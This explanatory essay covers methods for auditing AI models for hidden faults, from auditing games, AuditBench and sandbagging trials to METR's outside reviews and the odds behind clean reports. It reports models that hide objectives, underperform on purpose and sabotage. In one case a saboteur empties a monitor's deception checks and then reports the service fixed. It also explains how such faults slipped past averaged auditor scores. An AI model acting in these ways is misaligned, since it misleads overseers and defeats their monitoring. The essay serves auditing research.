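An auditor may find nothing because the model is sound or because the auditor is poor at finding faults. To tell which, researchers can hide a fault in a model and ask an auditor who doesn't know about it to investigate. They call this an auditing game. Wheeler tested DDC in a similar way, on a compiler he knew to be corrupt.

Marks and colleagues introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), where teams of researchers had to discover a goal that a model had learned to keep secret. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI investigator that later attempted the same task. A single agent working under realistic conditions succeeded only 13% of the time, partly because it tended to fixate on its first idea. When many agents investigated in parallel and another process combined their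 findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

With a 13% success rate each, even four independent agents would have a 43% chance of at least one success. Running many copies of the same agent therefore seems to have helped less than running that many independent agents would have, either because the copies missed the same things or because the process that combined their answers overlooked some correct ones. Anthropic also used this game while developing the agent, so the agent might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

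Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested investigators more broadly in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained them not to admit the behaviour when asked. An agent that could only talk to the models found the behaviour about 37% of the time, and the best additional tools raised this to more than 50%. The agent succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right, so someone using it on a real model would have to check many wrong guesses.

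One of the 14 behaviours shows how a tool can find a trigger. The model gave unusually enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally, so ordinary conversations rarely revealed the behaviour. The successful tool had the model write messages from imaginary users. Because the model's training had included Anthropic staff, some of these users said they worked at Anthropic. When the tool sent their messages back to the model, the model's behaviour changed and the investigator noticed.

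Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the kind of audit that their employer, Anthropic, runs before it releases a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and included two versions without this training. In one test, a saboteur had to repair a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The saboteur made the functions that look for signs of deception return empty lists, then reported that the service was fixed.

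An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts of the five models' behaviour. A human auditor had two hours to study the results and identified all five models correctly. The agent's own report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had nearly always flagged sabotage in individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of them, many of which showed other odd behaviour. The auditor found the missing cases by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

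This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The two harmless models also behaved worse than Anthropic's released ones, which made the comparison harder. If the agent had compared the saboteurs with a normal released model, it would have picked out all three by their average scores.

A skilled human team can fail to identify hidden faults. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained models to "sandbag", or perform below their true ability in tests. Auditors had up to 160 person-hours to study five models, two of which sandbagged. They classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly judged all three harmless models to be sandbagging. When they had a further 80 person-hours and could also train the models, they classified two correctly.

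Training on one correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. This training sometimes also improved harmless models, so the auditors couldn't use an improvement as proof of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging even when nobody has detected it.

These results suggest that the test set for an auditor should include sound models, because an auditor that flags everything will find every fault. It should also include faults that someone has tried to hide. Researchers who didn't build the auditor should choose the faults and keep them private, since published faults may end up in a later model's training data.

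Detection rates also depend heavily on how the fault got into the model. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents describing the behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on examples of it. An auditor should therefore not quote a single rate for all kinds of fault. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, favours progress through such measurable scores. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected in a comment that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. Scores are still useful for choosing between two auditors, but Ngo's objection applies to their coverage, because no trial can include a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

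### Deciding how much access to give

In the game that Marks and colleagues devised, a team's access determined whether it succeeded. In Anthropic's later experiments with agents, tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were also key to winning.

In AuditBench, by contrast, tools that used the model's internal activity helped mainly with the easier models, and the best tools needed only the model's text output. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because AuditBench didn't test training-data search. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents can fail even with a good tool. Some used a tool a few times and went back to ordinary conversation, while others couldn't tell useful evidence from noise. Before arranging deeper access, an auditor should check that it improves her final answers and not just the amount of evidence she collects.

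Interpretability tools, which describe a model's internal activity in terms people can understand, are still too unreliable to be the only basis for an audit. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* why Anthropic's team has shifted from trying to understand models completely to safety work that can help within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses some of these tools for monitoring, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

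The same statement gives a reason to keep developing them. Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve far more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An auditor who reads only what models write may therefore see less of the models' reasoning.

Interpretability is also better at finding a fault than at ruling one out. In *Whatever the Odds*, Henry (2026) quotes the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda, who is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that "failure to do so tells us little".

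Outside auditors have to negotiate for access. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, worked on very different terms in two recent studies of Anthropic. For one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the reviewers had only the company's internal report to work from, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

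For the other study, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, who held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. If those were Anthropic's own models, they belong in the record of models used in the audit.

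METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help competitors. The agreement let METR say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. Outside auditors should insist on at least the right to disclose this, so that readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

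Deep access also let METR disagree with Anthropic. METR saw a private version of the company's risk report and other unpublished data before completing its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In October 2026 METR also reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents.

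Some critics think this kind of arrangement offers little protection. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) replies in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges is right that an evaluator whose access the company can end has much less power than a bank supervisor. Even so, METR's published disagreement gave outsiders information they wouldn't have had from Anthropic's report alone.

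### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that the auditor starts with a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault. The audit detects 42% of such faults, the pooled rate of Anthropic's agents, and never raises a false alarm. Among 1,000 models like this one, 200 have the fault. The audit catches 84 of them and passes the other 116, along with all 800 sound models. The chance that a model with a clean report has the fault is therefore

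```
116 / (116 + 800)  ≈  13%
```

In general, if p is the starting chance of a fault and d is the detection rate, a clean report changes the chance to

```
p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)
```

What a second clean report adds depends on how the two auditors are related:

| Who has reported no fault | Faulty models that pass | All models that pass | Chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |
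| One auditor | 116 | 916 | 13% |
| Two independent auditors | 67 | 867 | 8% |
| Two auditors with the same blind spots | 116 | 916 | 13% |
| A sole auditor compromised by the fault | 200 | 1,000 | 20% |

A second, independent auditor finds 42% of the faults that the first one missed. An auditor with the same blind spots as the first finds none of them, so its report adds nothing. In the last case, the fault itself stops the auditor from reporting it, as a corrupted disassembler would hide a backdoor, so the chance of a fault is still 20% after a clean report.

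Most real pairs of auditors fall between independence and identical blind spots. If the second auditor finds 21% of what the first one missed, half the rate expected under independence, two clean reports lower the chance to about 10%. Organisers can measure the second auditor's rate on the first one's misses directly, by planting faults and counting how many of those the first auditor missed were found by the second. This rate is more useful than each auditor's separate score.

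Even if the auditors were fully independent, bringing the chance below 1% would take six clean reports. Improving detection is often a better use of money than adding auditors. A clean report from one auditor with an 80% detection rate would lower the chance to about 5%, which is lower than two independent auditors with 42% detection rates could bring it.

The assumption of no false alarms is generous. If the auditor also flagged 20% of sound models, it would flag 160 of them along with the 84 faulty ones, and only about a third of its alarms would be right. An alarm should start an investigation, as a mismatch in DDC should, and the auditors should agree beforehand who will pay for it.

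Auditors should write their reports separately, so that one auditor's first idea doesn't steer the others. They should then follow up each serious finding, even if only one of them reported it. A vote would discard such a lone finding, just as averaging hid two of the three saboteurs from Anthropic's agent. In the study of Colombian law, the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer.

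### Keeping some checks free of AI

Some of the work needs no AI. A short program can count missing alerts, add up scores, and compare the hashes of stored transcripts with hashes taken when the model produced them. If a developer has made training repeatable, an outsider can replay some steps and confirm which data went into them. These checks can show that nobody has altered the evidence, but not whether a model is deceptive.

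People should also read some transcripts chosen at random. The human auditor in Anthropic's trial read the transcripts with the highest scores, which was efficient because the AI grader had scored them accurately. If the grader had shared the saboteurs' fault and given sabotage low scores, he would probably never have seen the worst transcripts. A random sample doesn't depend on the grader, but it is poor at finding rare behaviour. A sample of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one case of sabotage if 1% of the transcripts contain it, but only about a 10% chance if 0.1% do.

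An older AI model can help if the auditor has a copy from before the new system existed. The new system can't have influenced that copy unless an agent running on the new system has since changed the software around it. But the older model may have influenced the new one. If M4 wrote M5's training data, an old copy of M4 is a poor choice, however carefully it was stored, and an old model from an unrelated family is better.

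Older models will also misjudge work beyond their ability. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated weaker models, because the judges accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected correct answers that differed from their own. An old auditor may therefore raise more false alarms about a capable new model, which a person will have to check. If a human reader finds a serious fault that the AI auditors passed, she should also question their other clean reports.

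### Whether AI auditors can check their successors

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, thinks developers can hand over much of the alignment work in stages, without first having to align a system far more intelligent than people. According to Transformer, he considers it much easier to build a model that is as good as people at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. Such a model could then help align its successors. Leike also says frontier models have become more aligned with each generation.

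Another argument for this plan is that human researchers may be unable to keep up if AI does most of the work of making models more capable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research doubts that current models are trustworthy, but he told Transformer that "if progress speeds up, you don't have better options".

Joe Carlsmith, an Anthropic researcher, thinks automating alignment research is especially important, but he points out that the plan is partly circular. An AI system capable enough to help would also be capable enough to do great harm, so developers would need a good deal of alignment before they could use it safely. His *Can we safely automate alignment research* considers whether the difficulty of evaluating the research will prevent people from automating it.

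Others doubt that good behaviour so far is much evidence. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher at the Astera Institute, told Transformer that models which seem aligned as chatbots may not stay aligned once they are more independent and capable. Transformer also warns that models could pass on their blind spots. For example, an instruction to check work carefully could gradually turn into an instruction to make work look carefully checked. The researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for deciding when a model is ready to do safety research alone.

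Experiments so far are most informative about the easier part of the job. Anthropic has tested AI agents that train other models to be less deceptive and less likely to flatter users. The researchers chose these tasks partly because public benchmarks can measure success, and contrasted them with alignment problems that are hard to supervise. An agent that does well on the measurable tasks might still produce convincing but mistaken work on the problems that are hard to supervise.

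Much of the disagreement is about clean reports. When an AI auditor finds sabotage, it can produce the transcript, which a person can judge without trusting the auditor. A clean report contains no such evidence, so its value depends on how reliably the auditor finds faults and whether the audited model's own faults could have affected the report. Developers can reasonably use related AI models to search for problems, since any confirmed finding is useful, but they shouldn't count those models' clean reports as independent evidence.

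### When the work exceeds what people can follow

People can sometimes check a result they couldn't have produced. An investigator can run DDC without understanding the machine code she compares. Someone who plants a fault knows the right answer, so she can score an AI auditor without following its reasoning. The human auditor in Anthropic's trial didn't need to read all 2,100 transcripts, because a few clear cases were enough to identify each saboteur.

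This works less well as faults become harder to recognise. A function that returns an empty list is plainly wrong in a safety monitor, but a slightly poor choice of experiment might be sabotage, an honest mistake or a good idea that the reader doesn't understand. Herd expects people to become less able to tell when a more intelligent model is fooling itself "and therefore fooling us". The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques, and that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

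Planted faults help only while people can invent faults that resemble the real ones. They can still do this for deleted data or hidden goals, but it is much harder for a long research programme whose errors no human expert would notice. For such work, people can choose the auditors and control what evidence they see, but can't check the answers themselves. If two auditors from separate model families agree that the work is sound, that is some evidence in its favour, but it is weaker because capable models often agree when they are wrong.
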